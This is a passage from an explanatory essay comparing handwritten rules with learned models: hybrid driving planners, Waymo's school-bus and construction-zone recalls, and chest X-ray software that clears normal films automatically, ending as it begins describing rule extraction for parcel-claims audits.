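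*RAD-LAD* uses a simpler arrangement. LAD is a small language model that takes a description of the scene and proposes a trajectory in about 43 milliseconds, or 102 if it first writes a few words of reasoning. The hybrid adds LAD's proposal and some shifted copies of it to the candidates from RAD, the rule-based planner, and the rules score them all. LAD can suggest a manoeuvre that RAD did not generate, but the car carries it out only if it gets the highest score.

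Le Large and colleagues' *Mosaic* combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner that already includes some rules. It applies the same safety check to both planners, rejecting any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring formula chooses between the trajectories that pass, and if neither does, the car brakes hard. On Val14, this cut at-fault collisions from 25 for each planner alone to 16. Some of the improvement comes from emergency braking about twice as strong as before.

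Hallgarten and colleagues built an earlier hybrid in which a language model picks a manoeuvre, such as merging left or overtaking, from a short list once a second, and PDM-Closed works out the trajectory. Their best version used a model with 7 billion parameters, and a version with 13 billion did worse.

| Hybrid | Rules alone on interPlan | Learned part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAH-Drive | 40 | 62 | 64 |
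| RAD-LAD | 72 | 40 | 74 |
| Mosaic | 41 | 44 | 54 |
| Language model with PDM-Closed | 42 | 16 | 53 |

SAH-Drive and RAD-LAD each score only two points higher than their stronger component, which is the learned planner in SAH-Drive and the rules in RAD-LAD. In a test of 80 scenes, two points is equivalent to fewer than two scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score. The other two hybrids, in which neither part did well alone, gained much more from combining planners. SAH-Drive's learned planner depends on explicit scoring to choose among its candidates, so that planner's score of 62 isn't a purely learned result.

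The hybrids differ in how much performance they lose on ordinary roads. SAH-Drive scores 90 on Val14 with reactive traffic, two points below PDM-Closed, but scores 22 points above it on interPlan. If the two scores are comparable, SAH-Drive has the higher average only when scenes like those in interPlan make up more than about 8% of driving, since 0.08 × 22 is roughly 0.92 × 2. A developer who looked only at average performance on real traffic would probably reject it. SAH-Drive's slowest steps also take about a second, ten times as long as PDM-Closed's, although its total computing time is similar. RAD-LAD scores about the same as PDM-Closed on Val14.

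### How far the claim about rules holds

Explicit trajectory checks carried over best to unfamiliar scenes. A collision check works the same way for a parked van and a row of barrels, provided that the perception system detects them. PDM-Closed had the fewest collisions in the work zones, and adding rule-based checks to Pluto raised its score from 32.7 to 57.5. These results support the argument that a rule applies equally to common and rare cases, as long as its condition is general enough.

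Rules for manoeuvres generalised much less well. PDM-Closed could not change lanes until someone added that ability, and its rule for staying in the centre of the lane led it the wrong way around cones. RAD's results show that developers can fill such gaps with little effort once they know about them.

The claim that rules beat learned planners in rare scenes also depends on which planners are compared. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a learned planner against simulated traffic that was trained to create difficult situations. The learned planner scored 45.9 on the 80 interPlan scenes, above PDM-Closed's 41.8 but far below RAD's 72. On a separate set of rare scenes, PDM-Closed scored 45.9 and the learned planner 40.7. These are all simulator results, and *Dash2Sim* does not establish whether such differences predict performance on real roads.

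In some hybrids, PDM-Closed is the efficient pipeline and the learned model is the fallback for rare cases, the reverse of what one would expect from the claim about rules. The clearest example, described in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), hands control to a learned planner only when every rule-based candidate scores zero. That works when an obstacle blocks the lane, because each candidate would then hit it, leave the road or make no progress. It would probably not work when the car needs to change lanes to stay on its route, because staying in the wrong lane still scores well. SAH-Drive, which also switches by score, shows the same weakness. It raised the score for overtaking parked vehicles from 9 to 78, but its scores in the three types of lane-change scene rose only from 62 to 63 or 64.

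## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. These failures are unusually well documented because Austin's school buses carry cameras and US rules require companies to report safety defects. The cars broke a Texas law that requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus to stop, and stay stopped, when the bus is showing its stop signals. These signals are flashing red lights and the stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side.

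### Atlanta, Austin and the first recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, past the extended stop arm. After a media report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), puts Waymo's driving at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. Given that mileage, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

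Waymo's own explanation appears in the recall filing it submitted on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure had four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. A separate feature, meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses, checked whether the car was in the way.
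3. The system concluded that it might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car set off again to clear the way, while the bus was still showing its signals.

The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, which began with a software release dated 20 August. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of stopped school buses its vehicles had passed. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

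Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

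### Why a one-sentence rule is hard to follow

A car has to recognise the bus and its signals before it can apply the rule, and what it can see depends on its position. The Atlanta car approached from the right, while the stop arm was on the left. From the right, the clearest signs were the lights and the crossing arm, a bar at the front of the bus that keeps children from walking too close.

The car must also work out whether the rule applies to it. In most states, oncoming traffic doesn't have to stop if a median divides the road. One of the Austin incidents happened on a five-lane street with no median, where oncoming traffic still had to stop. In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars treated school buses differently in different places.

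Timing is also difficult because the letter's definition of an incident includes passing a bus that is still preparing to load, such as one whose stop arm has just begun to move. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 51 feet every second, so it may have to start braking before the arm is fully out.

The 2025 fault affected the last part of the rule, which is to stay stopped. The cars detected the bus and began to yield, but then another instruction led them to move. Each instruction was reasonable on its own. The engineers who maintained XCON, the expert system that configured computer orders, had similar trouble when new rules interacted with old ones.

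It is unclear from the recall filing which of these parts are learned models and which are explicit rules. Prediction is usually learned in modern driving software, while "do not block a priority vehicle" sounds like a rule an engineer wrote. If that guess is right, a change to a learned model triggered a previously harmless rule. The rule worked as intended, but it relied on a judgement about whether the car was in the way, and that judgement had become less reliable. The fix involved explicit priorities, and Waymo began to deploy it a little over six weeks after the first known event. This speed counts in favour of rules, although engineers first had to see the failure on real roads.

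### Failures after the fix

The incidents continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them.

One of the new incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs it from video. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car met a school bus coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the car waited, and a fifth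 followed the car.

The car had therefore behaved correctly until it fell back on a person, who introduced the error. The hybrid payment desk described earlier guards against this by applying whichever source's verdict is stricter. A similar rule might require a second agent to confirm before a car passes anything it has stopped for as a possible school bus. Some cars would then block traffic longer when there was no bus or the bus's signals were off.

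In its December letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses, including the criteria staff use when letting a car proceed. The November fix changed the priority between two instructions in the software, so it would not obviously have prevented a mistake by a remote agent. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman judged that the recall had not fully solved the problem. The NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

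On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the 2025 fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the filing, adds that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

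The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence about whether it helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 38 weeks of school followed before the query. If the fix had no effect on the weekly rate of incidents, about 80% of them would have come after it, because that period makes up 38 of the 47 weeks. If only a bare majority came after it, the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters, and if 95% did, the rate more than quadrupled. This calculation assumes that NHTSA's count covers both periods evenly and that the amount of driving did not change. To judge the fix, an outsider would need the incident counts by date, which NHTSA has not released.

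The public figures also appear to be incomplete. Austin had documented 19 incidents within a week of the fix and only four more by late January, so most of its known cases up to then probably came before the fix. If most of NHTSA's cases came after it, the agency must have learned of many missing from the district's published counts. Detection also varies between cities. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean that there were none or that nobody recorded them.

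### Construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo filed several other recalls in 2026, including one over flooded roads. The recalls over construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals most resemble the school bus case.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first of them. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had added some safeguards. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. According to the filing, the system may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

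Every planner in the simulator tests described earlier also had trouble with construction zones, where cones directed traffic out of its normal lanes. Those planners had perfect information about the objects around them, while Waymo's cars also had to recognise the zone. The update, which reached the whole fleet by 29 June, improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is sensible because it makes a car safer even before it has confirmed that it is in one.

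The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country, giving up coverage because it could not yet extend what the system could handle, and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

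The recall over hand signals, filed on the same day, concerns cars that stop for a police officer but may not stay stopped. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. An order to stop should last until someone cancels it, even if the officer disappears behind a van, so a system that reconsiders the scene many times a second needs some way to remember the order.

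The cars had this difficulty staying stopped for both school buses and police officers. In the bus fault and at least some of the construction-zone incidents, a legitimate aim, such as clearing the way or avoiding a hazard, also outweighed a prohibition that should have been absolute. Even if engineers wrote the prohibition as an explicit rule, they would still have to decide how it ranks against every other reason the car might have to move.

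The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at a confusing row of cones, whereas human drivers' mistakes there are mostly unrelated. The seven Bay Area incidents are therefore weaker evidence of seven separate flaws, but a single gap in the software can put many cars in the same construction zone before anyone intervenes.

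### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, measured against what it describes as statistically comparable human benchmarks. Rivers repeats the figure alongside the recalls. Any such comparison has to estimate how many crashes people would have had over the same distance on similar roads. That estimate is open to dispute, because some roads are more dangerous than others and people don't report every crash.

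A gap this large would remain substantial even if the benchmark were considerably wrong. Suppose that human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had five. If the true human figure were only 50, the reduction would still be 90%. For school buses, the more important limitation is that the figure counts only crashes. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The crash record therefore includes none of them.

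The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a stopped bus is safe. By the rule of three, 23 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision on each pass is below about 13%. Even if some passes ended in serious crashes, the average would hardly change. Suppose that, over the distance in the example above, Waymo's cars also passed 100 stopped buses, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash each time. This would add 0.1 expected crashes to the five and lower the reduction from 95% to 94.9%.

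The 12 citations linked to the 2025 fault date from 25 September to 14 November, about seven weeks. Based on the published mileage, Waymo's cars would have driven some 14 million miles in that time. That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles, or 100 years of driving at 12,000 miles a year. The true rate of violations was higher, since not every incident led to a citation.

Failures per mile is a poor measure of this kind of problem, because cars drive almost none of their miles near a stopped school bus. The table uses invented frequencies to show how the failure rate depends on how often cars encounter one.

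| A car meets a stopped school bus every | Encounters in 14 million miles | Share that led to a citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 14,000 | about 0.09% |
| 10,000 miles | 1,400 | about 0.9% |
| 100,000 miles | 140 | about 9% |

All three rows are compatible with the same number of citations per mile and the same crash record. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That number would show which row applies.

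Austin's schools have reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a single school year, and officials say human drivers committed the vast majority of them, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. Peña is confident that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but the raw counts can't show this because they don't account for how often each encounters a stopped bus. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 25 of 5,000 violations, or 0.5%. If they also made up 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they broke the law at the average rate, but if they made up only 0.1%, they broke it at five times that rate.

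## Hidden subgroups and automatic clearance in chest X-ray reading

Nobody can write a rule for finding disease in a chest X-ray that is comparable to the one-sentence law on stopped school buses. The same disease looks different from patient to patient, and a shadow that matters in one person may be harmless in another. The work is therefore done by learned models and by radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical images. A hospital that uses a model has to choose which X-rays the model may handle alone and which it should defer to a radiologist.

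### Subgroups without labels

Models that read X-rays learn from coarse labels such as "fracture" or "abnormal", which each cover several kinds of case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and three colleagues, uses the term *hidden stratification* for data with unlabelled subgroups. The paper tests three ways of finding these subgroups.

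In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test films accordingly. One model tested this way found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone. The method is slow, and it misses any subgroup the expert did not think of, which is also the main weakness of handwritten rules.

*Error auditing* starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist looks through them for a pattern and labels only the subgroups that look suspicious. This takes less work than labeling every subgroup, but the radiologist has to notice the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to form one.

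In *algorithmic measurement*, software clusters films that the model represents similarly and compares the clusters' error rates. A person then has to work out what the films in a cluster with a high error rate have in common.

### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

The paper's most worrying result came from error auditing. The model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 films to detect 14 chest conditions. One was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Many of the collapsed lungs that the model missed had no drain, so Oakden-Rayner labelled every case in the test set by whether it had one.

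| Collapsed lungs | Share of cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |

The three values of the AUC, the ranking measure, were probably not calculated with the same labels or comparison films, since the weighted average of the subgroup values, 0.94 and 0.77, is 0.91, not the overall value of 0.87. The gap between the two subgroups is still large. A drain is easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, and the model had probably learned to detect the drain.

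Patients with a chest drain have already been diagnosed and treated, and are usually in little danger. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the patients without drains are the ones a detector could help. The overall score mostly reflects how well the model detects collapsed lungs that doctors have already diagnosed.

Clustering software could have pointed to the same problem. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the films of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the films in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters.

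Poor performance on a hidden subgroup is not always harmful. In the bone X-rays, the AUC was 0.76 for worn joints and 0.91 for abnormalities in general, but worn joints are rarely urgent. They were also poorly labelled, with only 60% marked as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which gaps in performance matter.

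### New hospitals and automatic searches

Moving a model to another hospital can create new subgroups. If one hospital's films carry a mark that happens to correlate with a disease, a model may learn the mark and then miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the mark. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes how Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT looked for such failures. The group trained thousands of models on data from one setting, ranked them by accuracy and ran them on data from a second. It found that the best model on average was the worst on subsets making up between 6% and 75% of the new data. Developers often assume that the ranking will carry over, but it may do so only on average.

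Some of the chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse for patients with an enlarged heart or central chest, or with conditions of the lining around the lungs. The group's algorithm, OODSelect, finds these subsets by looking for examples the top-ranked models get wrong. The group also tried to separate them from films that are simply hard to read. Because the algorithm searches for the worst subsets, the range indicates how much an average can hide, but it doesn't estimate how often a good model fails.

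Hospitals usually check subgroups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and sex. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, compared this with automatic *subgroup discovery* for a model that detects enlarged hearts. A general-purpose image model turned each film into a list of numbers. The method combined these with the heart model's predictions and sorted the films into 15 groups. The heart model was around 90% accurate on most groups, but the search consistently found some where its accuracy was below 60%. Dividing the same films by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

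To test whether the groups were real, Bissoto and colleagues added an artificial hospital tag to some of the films, more often to those with the disease. The method was not told which films had the tag, but the model's accuracy on the groups it found matched the model's true accuracy on films with and without the tag. Ordinary films can't be checked this way because nobody knows their hidden subgroups. The groups found in ordinary chest films did not closely match any recorded attribute. A hospital might therefore learn that its model fails on one group without learning what those patients have in common. It could still defer every film that the software assigns to that group, but it could not write the condition down as a rule that a doctor could check.

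A group can also score low because it consists mostly of false alarms. In a set of skin images, the method found a group of 738 on which the model was only 5% accurate. Of these images, 17 showed cancer, so a model that called all 738 cancerous would be right about 2% of them. The group therefore probably consists mostly of false alarms, which the method put together because it sorts images partly by the model's prediction. When cancer is this rare, a large group of false alarms is to be expected and need not indicate a neglected type of patient.

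Most attempts to improve a model's performance on a subgroup also require finding that subgroup first. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that training methods aimed at the worst-served subgroup generally assume that someone can already identify its members, at least roughly.

### How software decides that a film is normal

Some systems now issue the report on a normal film themselves, with no radiologist involved. They need not have learned what a normal chest looks like. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* used a commercial detector that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, and derived a normality score from the highest of them:

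$$\text{normality} = 100 - \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

If the highest score is 8, the normality score is 92, and a system with a threshold of 90 would clear the film. The system therefore treats a film as normal by default, unless a listed abnormality scores high enough. Broken ribs are not on this detector's list, so the system would clear a film that shows one unless the break happened to raise the score for a listed abnormality.

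With a higher threshold, the system clears fewer films but also misses fewer abnormal ones. Researchers usually describe a threshold by its sensitivity, the share of abnormal films that the system holds back for a radiologist.

### A Danish study of the threshold

Louis Plesner and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They used consecutive films from 1,961 adults, one per patient, at four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. The patients' median age was 72. Two chest radiologists who could not see the software's output labelled 1,231 films "remarkable" (showing something worth reporting) and 730 "unremarkable". The commercial software scored 85 findings, and the researchers again used the highest score.

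AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results for the three strictest thresholds, and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging gives those for the fourth. The numbers of films and the last two columns are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films missed | Coverage (share of all films cleared) | Share of cleared films that were remarkable |
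|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% (179) | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 47.1% (344) | 12 | 18% | 3% |
| 98% | 52.7% (385) | 25 | 21% | 6% |
| 95.4% | 63.2% (461) | 57 | 26% | 11% |

The first relaxation of the threshold is a much better tradeoff than the second. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99% clears 165 more unremarkable films and adds 11 misses, or 15 films per additional miss. Lowering it further to 98% clears only 41 more films and adds another 13 misses, about three films per additional miss.

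The hospitals' radiologists had themselves called 158 of the remarkable films unremarkable in their original reports, a sensitivity of 87.2%. To compare these misses with the software's, the researchers set the software's threshold so that it also missed 158. Another chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the original report. A miss was critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether somebody had already acted on the finding, or asked for another scan.

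| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

With the same number of misses, the software made nearly twice as many critical ones as the radiologists, the only statistically significant difference in the table. In *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting a film in light of the patient's situation, which the software does not do. Radiologists may also have seen some of the 100 insignificant findings and left them out of their reports. For both reasons, matching the radiologists' sensitivity would not make the software as safe as they are. Its critical misses fell to their level only when its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

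At the strictest threshold, the one miss was apparently a 49-year-old woman's broken rib, which was only slightly visible. The software missed it at every threshold, and the report did not mention it either. At 98%, the software also missed a tumour that resembled a harmless patch on the lining of the lung. The radiologist had reported it and referred the patient for a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray examination. At a threshold of 99%, the software would not have cleared the film automatically.

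As with the fraud detector, the average sensitivity could hide a consistent failure. The 12 films missed at 99% sensitivity could in principle all show the same rare disease. A study with 1,231 remarkable films cannot rule this out for diseases that appear in only a few of them.

### Larger studies and a misleading measure of safety

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of automatic clearance. Four of them show how much the results depend on who is being X-rayed. Most of the review's counts are approximate because they were reconstructed from published percentages.

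| Setting | Films | Coverage | Abnormal films missed | Sensitivity | Misses per 1,000 films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| Hospital patients in Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 97.6% | 50 |

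The Indian system missed a third of all the abnormal films it received, yet the last column makes the first three systems look about equally safe. The Indian system's cleared films look safe because only about 0.3% of the films it received were abnormal. The Singapore system was far better at recognising disease but had 50 times as many misses per 1,000 cleared films as the Indian system, because most of its patients had something wrong with them.

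The same effect can make a system look better than it is at detecting a single disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, discusses an emergency department where 99.7% of the software's negative results for collapsed lung were correct. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the software missed one of them. A program that never reported a collapsed lung would have been right for 98.8% of the patients.

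The Moscow figures call for some caution. They imply that practically every film the software passed to a radiologist was abnormal. That would make 45% of the films in a screening programme abnormal, while the review gives a usual share of 1% to 20%. With 290 misses, the software's sensitivity would be 99.5% if the true share were 10%, but only 95% if it were 1%. Vasilev also led the Moscow study, and the review rates the certainty of its combined evidence as low.

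Coverage figures from different studies can also measure different things. The review lists 28% coverage for an earlier Danish study by Plesner's group, but this is the share of normal films that the software cleared, which was about 8% of all films. In a hospital with many sick patients, radiologists still have to read most of the films even if the software clears half of the normal ones.

A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in the next. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, published in July 2026, ran one product at its standard setting in hospitals in two countries and found that its performance varied between them. The study could not identify the cause, but possibilities include differences in patients or equipment and more use of portable machines. It recommends testing the software locally before relying on it.

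### What plain rules can catch

These systems contain explicit rules, most of which keep unsuitable films away from the model. BraveCX, a tool that moves urgent films up the queue in American hospitals, is only for patients aged 18 or over, according to Medical Device Network. The detector with ten scores accepts front views but not side views. Plesner and colleagues excluded patients under 18 and films on which their software returned an error. A hospital could add a rule on image quality, such as deferring any film that is too dark or cuts off part of a lung.

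Rules like these work however rare the case is. If an adult clinic receives only one child's film in a year, the age rule will stop it, as long as the recorded date of birth is correct. If somebody has entered the wrong date or marked a side view as a front view, the rules won't stop the film.

The rules provide no further check once a film has passed them. The woman with the broken rib was an adult, and the software processed her film without an error. Her age and the type of view would not distinguish her film from a normal one.

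A rule could also look at the reason for the X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A rule could easily defer every such patient if the referring doctor had written down the smoking and the weight loss and software could pick them out of the request. The rule about pressure in a payment's purpose line also depended on the pressure being recognised first. The medical centre at Leiden University in the Netherlands ran into this difficulty when it tried to automate whole reports. According to the software company Oxipit, including the clinical context was too hard, and the hospital settled for sorting films into normal and abnormal.

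Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" has no agreed definition. A film that is normal for an old person with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy young person, and some odd-looking changes are expected after an operation. The detector with ten scores does not use earlier films, so it cannot distinguish new shadows from old ones. Nobody can specify what a system may ignore until doctors agree on it.

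### The case for clearing films automatically

The best argument for automation is how long patients wait for a reading. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Nash and colleagues. They cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. If one of those X-rays shows a tumour, the existing system has left the patient undiagnosed for a month, even though nobody has misread anything. In the United States, outpatients' waits for a reading more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a study cited by Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

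Suppose a department receives 1,000 films a week, with the same mix as in the Danish study, and can read 800. The backlog grows by 200 films a week, about 126 of them remarkable. Software set to 98% sensitivity would clear about 210 films a week, enough to stop the backlog growing, but about 13 of those would be remarkable, some of which radiologists would also have missed. At 99.9% sensitivity, it would wrongly clear fewer than one remarkable film a week, but it would clear only about 90 films, so the backlog would still grow by about 110 a week. The department has to weigh many late diagnoses against a few that may never be made.

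Software that only assists radiologists saves much less time. In one study in the November 2026 review, it cut the average reading time for a chest X-ray by 1.5 seconds, or about eight hours over 18,680 films. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that AI had no effect on workload in 56% of British radiology departments and increased it in 37%. The large savings come from films that no radiologist opens, as in Moscow, which reported a 43.7% fall in costs over five months.

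A more cautious option is to use the scores only to order the queue. Radiologists would still read every film but would start with those most likely to be abnormal. A film that the software wrongly ranked as normal would wait a long time, but a radiologist would eventually read it. The total amount of reading would stay the same, so an understaffed department would still fall behind.

Automatic clearance would also leave radiologists with a list of difficult films. Nash and colleagues expect them to tire faster on such a list, and to become less sure of what normal looks like if they seldom see it. Hospitals now find many errors by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, which they could not do for films that no radiologist has read. The report on a wrongly cleared film would look like any other normal report. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection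 of the cleared films. If one cleared film in 1,000 were a miss, they would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The Moscow group suggests having two independent AI products read every film and clearing it only if both find it normal. This applies the stricter verdict, as the payment desk does, and the group calculates that it would still save 40.4% of costs. In its review, the group also expects this to eliminate clinically significant errors. That seems unlikely, because two products trained on similar films will tend to miss the same faint abnormalities. Human readers also miss some of these. In the earlier Danish study, the software's only critical miss was a very faint pneumonia, and RSNA notes that the radiologist had also reported that film as normal.

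### Where hospitals may use it

European rules already allow automatic clearance. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a European certificate as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk levels. It removes from the radiologist's list any films it rates as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. In June 2025, Oxipit said that its software was reporting up to 80% of the routine healthy films at a large public Lithuanian clinic that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. That figure does not measure missed disease. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, chose to begin with a pilot in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal films for radiologists, and may consider letting it work alone later.

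British law does not allow AI to clear X-rays on its own. The regulations on medical radiation require a trained person to take responsibility for evaluating every X-ray, and NHS guidance allows AI to support that decision but not replace it. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" and argued that the more a tool does alone, the more evidence its maker should have to provide.

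In September, a national commission proposed a way to gather that evidence. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new AI models would first be used under close supervision and approved for wider use only after they had proved safe in practice. Regulators would keep monitoring them after that. The recommendations do not themselves change the law on X-rays.

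In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its "breakthrough device" designation to First Read, a product that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Hall (2026) reports that a radiologist still has to approve the final version, so every film, including the normal ones, still reaches a person.

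## Rules combined with language models in claims audits and invoice payments

Auditors who settle disputes over damaged parcels follow rules, though some of these exist only as habits, whereas radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. At the Chinese carrier SF Express, a party that disputes its liability for damage can appeal. An auditor looks the case up in several computer systems and approves or rejects the appeal. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn this work into a program and compare it with language models doing the same job.

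### Turning habits into code

The team recorded two expert auditors at work, including the windows they opened, their clicks and their typing. An AI model turned 476 of the 555 recordings into structured records of what the auditor had checked and decided, and a language model drafted 62 rules from such records. The first draft of the rules did not improve accuracy. On 111 cases, five language models averaged 69.2% with the rules in their instructions and 70.3% without them.

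The team then corrected the rules over eight rounds:

1. Run the rules on 10 to 20 cases that an auditor has already decided.
2. Sort each error into one of three types: no rule covers the case (*missing*), a rule applies but gives the wrong decision (*wrong*), or several rules apply and disagree (*conflict*).
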